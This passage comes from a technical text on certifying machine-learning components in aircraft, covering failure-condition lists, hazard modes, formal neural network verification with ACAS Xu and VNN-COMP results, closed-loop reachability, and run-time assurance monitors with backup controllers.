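| Network | Robustness failure | Noise, tilt or stretching that was absent from the training data leads to wrong estimates |
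| Network | Out-of-distribution input | The filter blocks the picture, for example after a change of sensor, and no estimate follows |

A failure at one level can cause failures at the levels above it. For example, a slightly tilted camera image leads to a wrong estimate, which makes the combined data misleading, and the aircraft steers the wrong way.

The runway system also showed that an earlier definition of failure was too narrow. In 2023, Paul and colleagues had defined a failure mode as an aberrant behaviour of the component. This doesn't cover a network that occasionally misjudges an ordinary picture it has never seen before. Such errors are normal even when the design, the training and the computer are all in order, because no developer expects a network to be right every time. If a safety assessment listed only aberrant behaviours, C1 would be false, because the list would omit errors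 that could steer an aircraft off the runway.

In 2026, Paul and colleagues therefore widened the definition of a failure condition to cover anything the network does that can cause a failure condition at a higher level, such as incorrect steering. This includes errors that are acceptable by the usual standards of machine learning.

The new definition also required a change to C2, because no requirement on the component could prevent such an error. The filter accepts the picture because the picture is normal. The network cannot detect the error because it has only its training to check the estimate against. Requiring the network never to be wrong would be pointless, since nobody could build such a network.

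Only something outside the component can catch the error. The revised C2 requires a mitigation for each listed failure condition, either in the component's own requirements or in those of the components that receive its output. For the runway system, the mitigation is a requirement that the flight management system announce a failure if the three estimates keep disagreeing.

The revised argument therefore also assumes that the downstream component meets its requirements. Paul and colleagues require the Innocuity argument to show only that these requirements exist and are sufficient. Whoever certifies the flight management system has to show separately that it meets them. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the Innocuity argument for the network can be complete while the aircraft is still unsafe.

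Some mitigations do remain inside the component. To address robustness failures, Paul and colleagues require the training data to include all known variations that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions, apart from deliberate attacks. This requirement applies to the data, not to the trained network's behaviour. The developers could add thousands of tilted pictures to the training set, meet the requirement in full, and still get a network that misjudges some tilted pictures. The requirement also leaves out any variation that nobody has thought of. Paul and colleagues describe it as notional and do not assess its quality. It probably makes wrong estimates rarer, but that is not enough for a proof by contradiction.

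### A short list that is complete

C1 is better defended by classifying the component's possible outputs than by relying on reviewers' diligence. Nobody can list every *cause* of a wrong estimate, but the flight management system receives only the estimates. In each cycle, the component delivers an estimate that is good enough, one that is not, or none in time. The only failures are therefore "wrong output" and "no output". Ordinary safety assessments already work like this. GE's assessment, for example, covers both loss and malfunction of every function.

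This list is complete as a matter of logic, whatever the input. If snow along one edge of the runway causes the network to make an error, that error is already on the list as a wrong output, even if nobody anticipated snow.

The defence succeeds, but it makes C2 much harder to satisfy. An engineer who lists "snow along one edge" can collect pictures of snow, retrain the network and measure the improvement. Listing "wrong output" instead means the engineer doesn't have to predict causes, but the system must then tolerate an error of any size, at any moment and for any reason. Suppose the flight management system rejects any estimate that jumps by 10 metres between two pictures, since no aircraft moves sideways that fast. This catches a sudden large error from any cause, but it misses an estimate that drifts by 10 centimetres per picture until the aircraft is near the edge.

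To be complete, the list must also cover every way the component can affect its surroundings. A network on a shared computer could use so much memory or processing time that it delays another program, even when all its own estimates are correct. Aircraft computers guard against this by giving each program a fixed *partition*. ADIMA, the system that identifies LEDs from their voltage curves, has a partition of one megabyte, and Luettig and colleagues chose its classifier to fit. An engineer who relies on the short list needs evidence that the partition works.

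Outputs can also do harm in combination. An estimate half a metre too far left or right may be harmless, but a network that alternates between the two could make the aircraft swerve. "Wrong output" must therefore include harmful sequences of outputs, and errors that several networks make at the same time. One entry in GE's list, misleading data from the combined set, allows for simultaneous errors.

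A longer list of causes is still useful alongside the short one, even though it will never be complete. Each time engineers remove a cause, wrong outputs become less frequent, so the rest of the system has fewer to catch.

### Accurate outputs can be hazardous

The short list has a gap if "wrong" means "inaccurate". Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, examine how a learned component's outputs can bring a system into a hazardous state. They call each way of doing so a *hazard contribution mode*. They ask whether the component is performing as its developers expected from validation, and whether the output is accurate. This gives four modes:

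- **Expected and accurate:** A car's lane-keeping function correctly locates lane markings and measures the distance to them. But they are old markings that a road crew has removed, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane.
- **Expected with error:** Small errors in the sensors and their placement add up, so the lane boundary seems farther away than it is. The car leaves its lane while trying to stay in it.
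- **Unexpected and accurate:** A drone has learned by trial and error that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. It meets another aircraft head-on at short range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right. The drone banks left, into the other aircraft's path.
- **Unexpected with error:** A car's pedestrian detector did well on average in validation, but it misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake.

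Here, an output is "accurate" if it is close to the best possible output according to the reference the developers used in training. The drone's turn is accurate because it earns the highest reward in training, even though the rules forbid it.

A conventional list of failure modes would probably omit the first and third examples, because nothing in the component has failed. It would also include failures that never hurt anyone. Smith and colleagues therefore propose using their modes alongside the usual failure analysis.

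They also separate three limits on the size of an error: the limit for calling an output accurate, the limit in the requirement, and the limit beyond which the output is unsafe. The safety limit can be narrower than the limit in the requirement. In the earlier example it was wider, because the record allowed an error of 0.3 metres and harm began at 4 metres. But suppose that snowploughs have cleared only a narrow strip of the runway, so that an error of 0.2 metres would put a wheel into the snowbank. An estimate that is 0.25 metres off then meets its requirement and still causes harm.

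The two entries on the short list should therefore be "no output" and "harmful output", where an output is harmful if it lies in the harm set H(x). C1 is still true by logic, but C2 becomes harder again, because checks for inaccuracy do not catch accurate outputs that cause harm. If a truck stands on the centre line and three networks all estimate the aircraft's position perfectly, their estimates agree and the flight management system does not announce a failure. Another safeguard, such as a system that detects obstacles, has to provide the mitigation.

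The best remedy depends on the mode. When a component performs as expected, Smith and colleagues rely mostly on prevention. For example, developers can include known hazardous conditions, such as removed lane markings, in the training data, or change the training objective to penalize dangerous errors more than harmless ones. Unexpected performance is harder to prevent, so Smith and colleagues rely more on detecting and containing it in operation, for instance with monitors and independently designed backups.

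Smith and colleagues say that their account of the modes, causes and remedies is not complete. The four modes cover every output, since each output is either expected or not and either accurate or not, so the gaps are in the causes and remedies listed under each mode. Their sample argument for the expected and accurate mode shows this. One branch lets a component produce hazardous outputs if the system masks them, which assumes that the system can detect when an output has crossed the safety threshold. The lane-keeping car would have to notice that the markings are no longer valid, which the component failed to do.

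### Defeaters in the ADIMA argument

If engineers cannot show that a list is complete, they can still record their doubts about it. A *defeater* is a recorded doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of an assurance argument. For example, "There may be a failure condition that nobody has identified" is a defeater for C1. Engineers can answer a defeater with evidence or change the design so that it no longer matters. Otherwise, they can leave it open and let the regulator judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

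For the emergency-lighting version of ADIMA, which has level A, Luettig and colleagues base their case for Innocuity on a list, as GE's researchers do, but theirs is a list of causes. They identify the sources of unintended behaviour in a neural network as instability, poor generalisation, inputs from outside the training distribution, drift in the data over time, and gaps in the data or in the operational design domain. Their further premises are that neither adding 10% noise to the data nor changing the network affects performance, and that outliers do not make the system unsafe.

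The entries for noise and for changes to the network are blank in the paper's table of evidence, but Luettig and colleagues refer readers to an online repository for the complete list.

They mark several premises as necessary but not yet supported, and treat these as defeaters. The doubts they discuss include the following:

- The developers analysed which factors affect the voltage curves, but it is hard to validate that the resulting design domain is complete.
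- Unusual combinations of conditions are hard to define when there are many parameters, and data on them are hard to find.
- Nobody knows which properties of a model, or which methods of analysis, a reviewer would need in order to judge that the model is adequate.
- Measurements alone cannot extend the design domain to devices other than LEDs.
- There is no quantitative measure of whether the test data are sufficient.
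- The developers may not have covered every source of unintended behaviour.

The last doubt is the same as the doubt about C1, which suggests that GE's particular wording is not the source of the problem. The doubt is stronger for a list of causes than for a list of outputs, because no logical division guarantees that the list of causes is complete.

ADIMA's intended accuracy is 100%, with a tolerance of one in a million. The classifier got all 320 validation curves right, but even if the curves were independent and fully representative, the zero-failure bound would only support an error rate below 3/320, or about 1 in 107. Supporting a claim of one in a million by testing alone would take about 3 million curves without an error. An engineer could reasonably cite the physics of LEDs as further evidence, but the argument would then have to include that physics as a premise.

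Recording a defeater does not make the system safer, but it lets a regulator see which steps lack support and decide how much that matters for the system in question. The same identification method also controls cabin lighting, where a failed light has no effect on safety, and Luettig and colleagues mark part of the argument as unnecessary for that version. An open doubt about rare combinations of conditions might be tolerable there, but much less so for emergency lighting.

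A list of defeaters can be incomplete as well, since somebody has to think of each one. General doubts help somewhat. The doubt about the design domain was broad enough to cover the odd green LED that the classifier took for a blue one, although nothing in it suggested that the problem would be a green LED.

### Three systems, three arguments

GE's researchers wrote C1 and C2 in general terms so that other engineers could reuse them for other networks. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how far an argument can be reused. It applies the Overarching Properties to three publicly available aviation applications of machine learning, which differ in purpose, training process and data, and uses defeaters to record the remaining doubts. The three arguments share some features, but their strategies for demonstrating assurance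 differ with the technology and its use.

The GE and ADIMA arguments differ in a similar way. The runway system's last defence against a wrong estimate is a comparison in the flight management system. ADIMA instead relies on its autoencoder to reject motors in LED sockets, a hazard the runway system does not have. C1 and C2 can serve as a template, but each new system needs its own list of failures and mitigations.

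Späth and colleagues think this kind of argument would help regulators, who could compare different applicants' arguments for similar technologies and gradually identify the best practices. A regulator who had read ten arguments for camera networks would notice if the eleventh omitted a failure condition that all the others included. Such a comparison would be better evidence for C1 than one reviewer's judgement, though it would not reveal a failure condition that every applicant had missed. Three applications are also a small sample, and two of the paper's authors, Daw and Holloway, have worked on the Overarching Properties for years. The paper shows that the approach can be used, but it does not independently test whether the approach catches dangerous systems.

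### What the 2026 report leaves open

Paul and colleagues write that several challenging questions remain before anyone can rigorously validate their arguments. Two data questions are how to define an abnormal input when the inputs are as complex as camera pictures, and how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents complicated operating conditions. The filter cannot block abnormal pictures without such a definition, and the case for Correctness assumes that the dataset is representative.

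They also ask whether the arguments could use explanations of a network's design. A good enough explanation might let engineers return to the reading by parts without needing the ad hoc solution. For now, the argument treats the network as a black box.

The remaining questions bear directly on C2. Paul and colleagues ask for robust ways to detect a network's failures during operation, and for a way to measure how often it fails, as engineers do for traditional sensors. If a sensor's maker can state that the sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, an engineer can work out whether a proposed backup is good enough. Without such a figure for the network, the engineer can show that every failure condition on the list has a mitigation, but not how often harm will occur despite those mitigations.

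## Can a harmful output be proved impossible for every input?

GE's argument treats the network as a black box, but engineers who have the weights know exactly what the network computes. A trained network is a fixed formula, and a proof can settle a question about a formula for infinitely many inputs at once. *Neural network verification* takes a network f and a region X of inputs, and asks:

Is there any x in X for which f(x) ∈ H(x)?

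If a tool proves that no input in X produces a harmful output, the network is innocuous by behaviour everywhere in X. A single harmful input, called a *counterexample*, is enough to show that it is not.

This question can be asked without defining the correct output. Suppose two aircraft are close together and flying straight at each other, and a network is advising one of them. Engineers may disagree about whether that aircraft should turn left or right, but they can agree that "carry on" is harmful and check whether the network ever advises it.

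The answer also doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs, so it still holds after a distribution shift as long as the new situations stay inside X. For example, no test within 3 metres of the centre line exposes the fault in g, the runway network from earlier. But a verification tool that checks whether g is ever more than 4 metres wrong between 0 and 10 metres will return a position such as 6 metres, where the error is 6 metres.

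### Two neurons and a bound

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each take any value from 0 to 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an output y above 1.5 would cause harm. The simplest verification method, *interval bounds*, computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range, so y is at most 2.

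This result is inconclusive. The bound of 2 is above 1.5, but the method doesn't show that any input produces an output of 2. In fact none does, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1. The method treats the two neurons separately, so it ignores that they share the same x₂.

The remedy is to split the region and calculate the bounds again for each half:

| Range of x₂ | h₁ is at most | h₂ is at most | y is at most |
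|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every input lies in one of the two halves, so y never exceeds 1.5 and the network is safe. The true maximum is 1, which the network reaches whenever x₁ is 1.

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a harmful network harmless. Interval bounds are sound because the range they give always contains the true range, even when it is loose. A loose bound can still prevent the method from reaching a conclusion.

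A method is *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Splitting x₂ into k equal pieces gives a bound of 1 + 1/k, so ten pieces give 1.1. If harm began at anything above 1, this method would never finish, because the bound stays above 1 for every k. Splitting on whether each neuron is on or off does reach an answer. The output y is 2x₁ − 1 with both neurons on, x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂ − 1 with only one on, and 0 with both off, so it cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases.

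Alternating between bounding and splitting is called *branch and bound*, and its running time depends on the number of splits. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving the range of each of the 128 grey values in the runway network's picture gives about 3 × 10³⁸. Splitting on n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

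Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

Here x₂ cancels out, and the proof needs no split. The best current tools combine linear bounds like this one with branch and bound.

### Reluplex and the collision avoidance networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, which are a weak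 or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could still miss a faulty region between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead checked ten properties of the networks over whole regions of inputs. Its tool extends a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a neuron's output temporarily differ from max(0, z), then repairs the violation, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only if repeated repairs fail. After it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the rest were often already determined, so it examined far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases.

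Two of the properties state that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and certain other conditions hold. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 hours in total. A third property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Another property states that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex tried to prove this for only one network and ran out of time.

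After 11 hours, another check found a counterexample, an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. Katz and colleagues report that the developers would correct it by retraining.

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, used a later tool on the Boeing network mentioned earlier. They obtained a proof for close encounters between aircraft flying in the same direction, but found counterexamples for an incoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Random tests seldom land exactly on the edge of an input region, which a verification tool covers as thoroughly as the middle.

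### What the tools can do now

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The main part of the 2025 competition had 16 sets of problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in that part (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

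*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 problems in 24 main sets. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers, and the winner solved all of them. Without that set, it solved 91%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

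Three tools solved all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. A developer who retrains the networks can therefore repeat all the checks in at most six hours. This makes a proof easy to replace if the new network still has the property, whereas failure-free miles driven with an old version provide little evidence about a new one.

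The winner's results on other sets show what makes a problem hard:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
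| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Whether the tools succeed depends on more than a network's size. They had no trouble with the largest network, partly because some of its problems change only one pixel of one photograph. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their calculations are harder to bound. For traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no tool proved that a property held for those networks.

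The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted and how much time they allowed, so it isn't the share of real safety questions that a tool could answer. But the runway network, with its 160 neurons, is small for this competition. If it uses common types of neuron, the tools could probably answer many precise questions about it, and the difficulty is stating the right one.

### How to describe every runway picture

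For ACAS Xu, an engineer can define the input region as a range for each distance, angle and speed. Cofer suggests that for networks like this, whose inputs are a few well-defined sensor readings, engineers may be able to demonstrate the absence of unintended functions, even at level A. He explicitly excludes networks that take images as input.

For the runway network, X would have to contain every picture the camera could take of any runway, and nobody can define that set by limits on 128 grey values. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, reach the same conclusion about the perception systems of driverless cars. They consider the specifications of these systems unbounded and unsuited to formal constraints.

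Researchers often use a small box around a known picture instead. They let every pixel change by a small amount and check that the network's answer stays the same. Durand and colleagues point out that this models sensor noise but not a change in brightness or scale. Suppose the box allows each grey value to change by 2 levels out of 255. If a cloud moves away and every value rises by 20, the new picture is far outside the box, though a pilot would hardly notice the difference.

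Training a network for larger boxes lowers its accuracy, and proofs still succeed for fewer pictures. In 2026 the competition included networks trained to make such proofs easier. One classifies 84% of small pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer both correct and stable for 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2 levels. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer for 35% over that larger range.

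Khlaaf and Ryan also object that nobody can list every future picture to draw a box around, so it is unclear what safety claim such a proof supports. Their objection is sound for innocuity, because a box around each training picture establishes local robustness near those pictures but leaves the rest of X uncovered.

X is easy to choose if the harm does not depend on the situation. Suppose a network commands the nose wheel directly and any angle above 60 degrees would break the wheel. X can then be the set of all possible grids of grey values, including those that show no runway. But a line of ordinary code that limits the angle would prevent the same harm.

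The best general reply is to place an *image generator*, a neural network that draws a picture from a few numbers, in front of the network and verify the two together. In one set of competition problems, about a taxiing aircraft, the combined network has four inputs instead of one for each pixel. They are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. Another set uses generated road pictures with a vehicle ahead. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters, and the two best tools solved 20 of 21 problems.

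The generator also gives the tool a true position to compare the estimate with, which a camera network's weights alone cannot provide. The true position is an input to the combined network, so the harm set can refer to it.

The proof then covers every picture the generator can produce. If its training data included no snow along one edge of the runway, the generator may be unable to produce pictures with snow there, and the proof will not apply to them. Engineers still need evidence that each real picture closely resembles some generated one. They could add a filter that rejects pictures unlike anything the generator can produce, and extend the proof to a small box around each generated picture. An unforeseen picture would then usually lead to a missing estimate instead of an unverified one. But the boxes would have to be as wide as the filter's tolerance, which makes the proof harder.

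Exact geometry can replace a learned generator, but so far only for very small changes. One set of problems uses detailed 3D scans of rooms to bound the value of every pixel as the camera moves. The winner solved 99 of 100 problems, but the examples Ladner and colleagues list are movements of a hundredth of a millimetre and a four-thousandth of a degree.

### From one output to a whole flight

Even with a perfect description of the inputs, a proof covers only one output at a time, while the safety of a flight depends on a long sequence of outputs. A network that never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead could still alternate between left and right every second, keeping the aircraft on a roughly straight path. Each advisory would pass the check, but the aircraft could still collide. Conversely, failing to advise a turn at minimum distance does no harm if the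 network always advises one early enough that the aircraft never gets that close.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, note that researchers usually check ACAS Xu one output at a time, and they propose properties for the system as a whole. The method for checking these is *closed-loop reachability*. It starts with a set S₀ of possible states of the aircraft and repeats one calculation:

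Sₖ₊₁ ⊇ { F(s, f(s), w) : s ∈ Sₖ, w ∈ W }

Here F describes how the aircraft moves, and W is the set of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that the engineers allow for. Each new set contains every state the aircraft could reach in the next step. If none of these sets contains a collision, the encounter is safe for the period the calculation covers.

For a runway example, suppose that a verification tool has proved that a network's distance estimate is never off by more than 1 metre while the aircraft is within 10 metres of the centre line. Once a second, the autopilot removes half of the estimated distance, and a gust can push the aircraft up to 0.2 metres sideways. If the aircraft is at most d metres from the line, a second later it is at most

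d/2 + 0.5 + 0.2

metres away. Starting from 3 metres, the limits are 2.2, 1.8, 1.6 and so on. One step is already enough for a lasting guarantee. Any aircraft within 3 metres of the line at one step is still within 3 metres at the next, so the same argument applies again. If gusts can push it 3 metres, however, the limits rise to 5, 6 and 6.5 metres and approach 7.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies closed-loop reachability to systems inspired by ACAS Xu and related systems. Verification tools first bound the networks' outputs, and a reachability calculation then finds every way an encounter can develop. Networks giving horizontal or vertical advice could both be proved safe under bounded aircraft dynamics. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed those bounds, some encounters became potentially unsafe,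 as in the example with stronger gusts. Modifying the controllers, for instance to issue alerts more readily, could restore the guarantee.

The actual ACAS Xu design also switches between networks depending on the previous advisory, which makes the calculation harder. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, included this switching for the five networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude. With two tools, they could guarantee safety in every scenario they proposed, even though the aircraft's starting position was uncertain.

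These proofs depend on what the engineers assume about wind, the pilot's response and the other aircraft. The bounds can also loosen with each step until they can no longer rule out a collision that would never happen. A guarantee like the 3-metre limit avoids this because it needs only one step. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, for control tasks with two to six state variables. The winner settled all of them, proving six of the guarantees and finding counterexamples to the other six.

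### Can the tool itself be wrong?

Mathematical proofs about networks normally assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic themselves because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. The aircraft's computer also rounds, perhaps differently. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that outputs could differ between machines, so the same counterexample could violate the property on one and satisfy it on another.

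A safety margin deals with most of this problem. In the two-neuron example, splitting x₂ into two pieces gives a bound of exactly 1.5, so the slightest rounding error could push the output into the harmful range. Splitting it into ten pieces lowers the bound to 1.1, and that proof still holds on the real computer if engineers can show that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01. The tool must also include its own rounding errors in the bounds. PyRAT's developers aim to do this when the tool runs on ordinary processors.

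For a network with few inputs, engineers can avoid the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic by replacing the proof with an exhaustive test. Cofer suggests rounding each input to a value from the training data. Five inputs with 50 permitted values each give 312.5 million combinations, and engineers could run the network on all of them, using the same type of computer that will be used in flight. The rounding may make the network less accurate. This method would not work for the runway pictures, because even with only black and white pixels there are 2¹²⁸ possible pictures.

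Programming errors are a separate danger. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. These counts include false alarms, which waste time but do not endanger anyone. False proofs are more serious and harder to detect, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may all be correct, but the problems' designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

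The remedy is for a tool to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. The two-row table for the two-neuron network is such a proof. Anyone can check it by hand without trusting the program that chose where to split. Kaulen and colleagues say that requiring checkable proofs is a long-term goal of the competition.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

A correct proof covers only the harm set given to the tool. One of the original ACAS Xu properties shows how difficult it is to specify that set well. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The property had prohibited something harmless. Leaving out something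 harmful produces no counterexample, so that mistake can go unnoticed.

Engineers can reduce this risk by deriving the harm set from the accident they want to prevent. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian et al., 2019) defines the region in which each advisory is safe to give. Any advisory given outside its region counts as harmful, so engineers don't have to list dangerous situations one by one. The paper reports thousands of unsafe counterexamples in networks trained on a simplified collision avoidance policy.

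This approach still begins with a list of accidents. A harm set derived from collisions between two aircraft does not cover a third aircraft or a mountain, so a network that avoids every collision between the two may still turn towards one of these other hazards.

Engineers do not need to know the exact limits of the harms they have listed, however. If they are unsure where harm begins, they can make the harm set larger than necessary, because a proof that no output falls in a set also covers every smaller set inside it. In the earlier runway example, harm began at an error of 4 metres. A proof that the error never exceeds 2 metres is still sufficient if a later safety assessment lowers the limit to 3. If the set is too large, though, it will include harmless outputs that the network does produce, and the tool will report them as counterexamples.

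## Can the surrounding system make a wrong output harmless?

A proof about a network needs a description of its inputs, and nobody can describe every possible picture of a runway. Engineers can instead assume the network may return any output, and design the rest of the system so that no output can hurt anyone. In the notation used so far, they leave f(x) unchanged and shrink the harm set H(x) until it is empty.

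### Limits on range and authority

The simplest measure is a fixed limit on the output, such as a line of ordinary code that stops a network from turning the nose wheel beyond 60 degrees. This works when the same outputs are dangerous in every situation. It doesn't keep an aircraft on the runway, because even a small steering angle will take the aircraft off the side if the network holds that angle for long enough.

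Engineers can also limit a component's *authority*, meaning how much effect its outputs can have. For example, if a runway network's estimates can move the aircraft sideways at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and the aircraft takes 30 seconds to slow down after landing, even a network that returned random numbers could shift it by only 9 metres. Ignoring wind, an aircraft that touched down within 3 metres of the centre line would end up at most 12 metres from it, which is within the 22.5 metres on each side of a 45-metre-wide runway. But the same limit would prevent a good network from correcting for a gust that pushed the aircraft sideways at 1 metre per second. A fixed limit has to be tight enough for the most dangerous situation, so it is tighter than necessary in all the others.

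### The monitor, the switch and the backup

*Run-time assurance* lets the limit depend on the situation. Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, describes its main parts: a monitor that watches the untrusted component, a switch that disconnects it when safety is at risk, and a trusted backup that takes over. The backup can be much less capable than the network. For example, a delivery robot's backup might only be able to stop the robot.

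The monitor accepts a learned command only if the backup can still keep the system safe afterwards. Checking only that nothing has gone wrong yet would not be enough. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 5 metres from a wall, has not hit anything, but if it needs 10 metres to stop, the backup can no longer prevent the crash.

To state the rule exactly, let V be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. As before, F describes how the system moves, and W is the set of disturbances that the engineers allow for. In state s, the monitor accepts a command u only if

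F(s, u, w) ∈ V for every w in W

### A vehicle that must be able to stop

Consider a vehicle that approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². A network controls its speed and can command an acceleration of at most 2 m/s². The monitor checks the command every 0.1 seconds, so the vehicle follows an accepted command for 0.1 seconds before the monitor can intervene again. In the worst case, it accelerates for the whole period:

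distance covered = 10 · 0.1 + ½ · 2 · 0.1² = 1.01 m

speed afterwards = 10 + 2 · 0.1 = 10.2 m/s

braking distance = 10.2² / (2 · 5) ≈ 10.40 m

The vehicle needs about 11.4 metres in total, so the command may pass only if the gap exceeds that. Otherwise the switch hands over to the backup, which brakes. The monitor repeats the calculation each time with the current speed. At 20 m/s, the gap would have to exceed 42.8 metres.

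A monitor that checks the actual command can permit more. Holding the speed for 0.1 seconds and then braking takes 11.0 metres, so with a gap of 11.2 metres the monitor can let the network hold its speed but not accelerate.

Under this rule, a vehicle that starts in V never hits the obstacle. Suppose that at the start of a period, the backup can stop the vehicle in time. If the monitor accepts the command, the backup can still stop it in time at the end of the period, because this is what the monitor checked. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup brakes at once, while there is still room to stop. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

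The argument does not depend on the network's weights, training data or test scores, so it would still hold if an engineer retrained the network every night or replaced its weights with random numbers. The vehicle might make little progress because the backup would keep braking, but it would not crash. Cofer writes that the learned component "may still contain surprises", but that the architecture prevents them from affecting safety.

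The argument depends on the assumed braking rate and sensor accuracy. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², a vehicle that accelerates at the 11.4-metre limit will hit the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s. If instead the sensor overestimates the gap by 1 metre, the vehicle will hit it at about 3.2 m/s. Engineers can assume the weaker braking, but then the monitor has to intervene at 14.0 metres, even on a dry road.

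### Does the network still need assurance of its own?

Brat and Pai recommend making the monitor simpler than the component it watches, and developing it with rigour that matches the worst consequence it is meant to prevent. They also want engineers to verify that the backup is safe starting from every state in which the monitor might activate it.

Brat and Pai disagree in part with ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), an industry standard on using run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. They say the standard supports run-time assurance for functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process, although it warns designers not to use it to make up for a poor design. Brat and Pai keep all the usual obligations for the function being limited, as a second layer of defence.

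A second layer is useful when one of the argument's assumptions fails. Suppose the brakes are weaker than expected on 1 trip in 10,000. A poor network that drives up to the monitor's limit on every trip could crash on each of those trips. If a better network reaches the limit on only 1 trip in 1,000, and the two events are unrelated, they coincide on 1 trip in 10 million. The network's quality therefore still matters, but the engineers need much weaker evidence for it.

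### Run-time assurance in the air and on the taxiway

Military aircraft already use a system of this kind. Brat and Pai describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond. According to a University of Houston seminar brochure (2022), an instructor in another aircraft radioed a student pilot to recover as the student's jet dived past 12,500 feet. The instructor repeated the order at 11,000 feet and at 9,000 feet, when Auto-GCAS recovered the jet. The untrusted component in this case was a person, but the same argument applies to a learned model.

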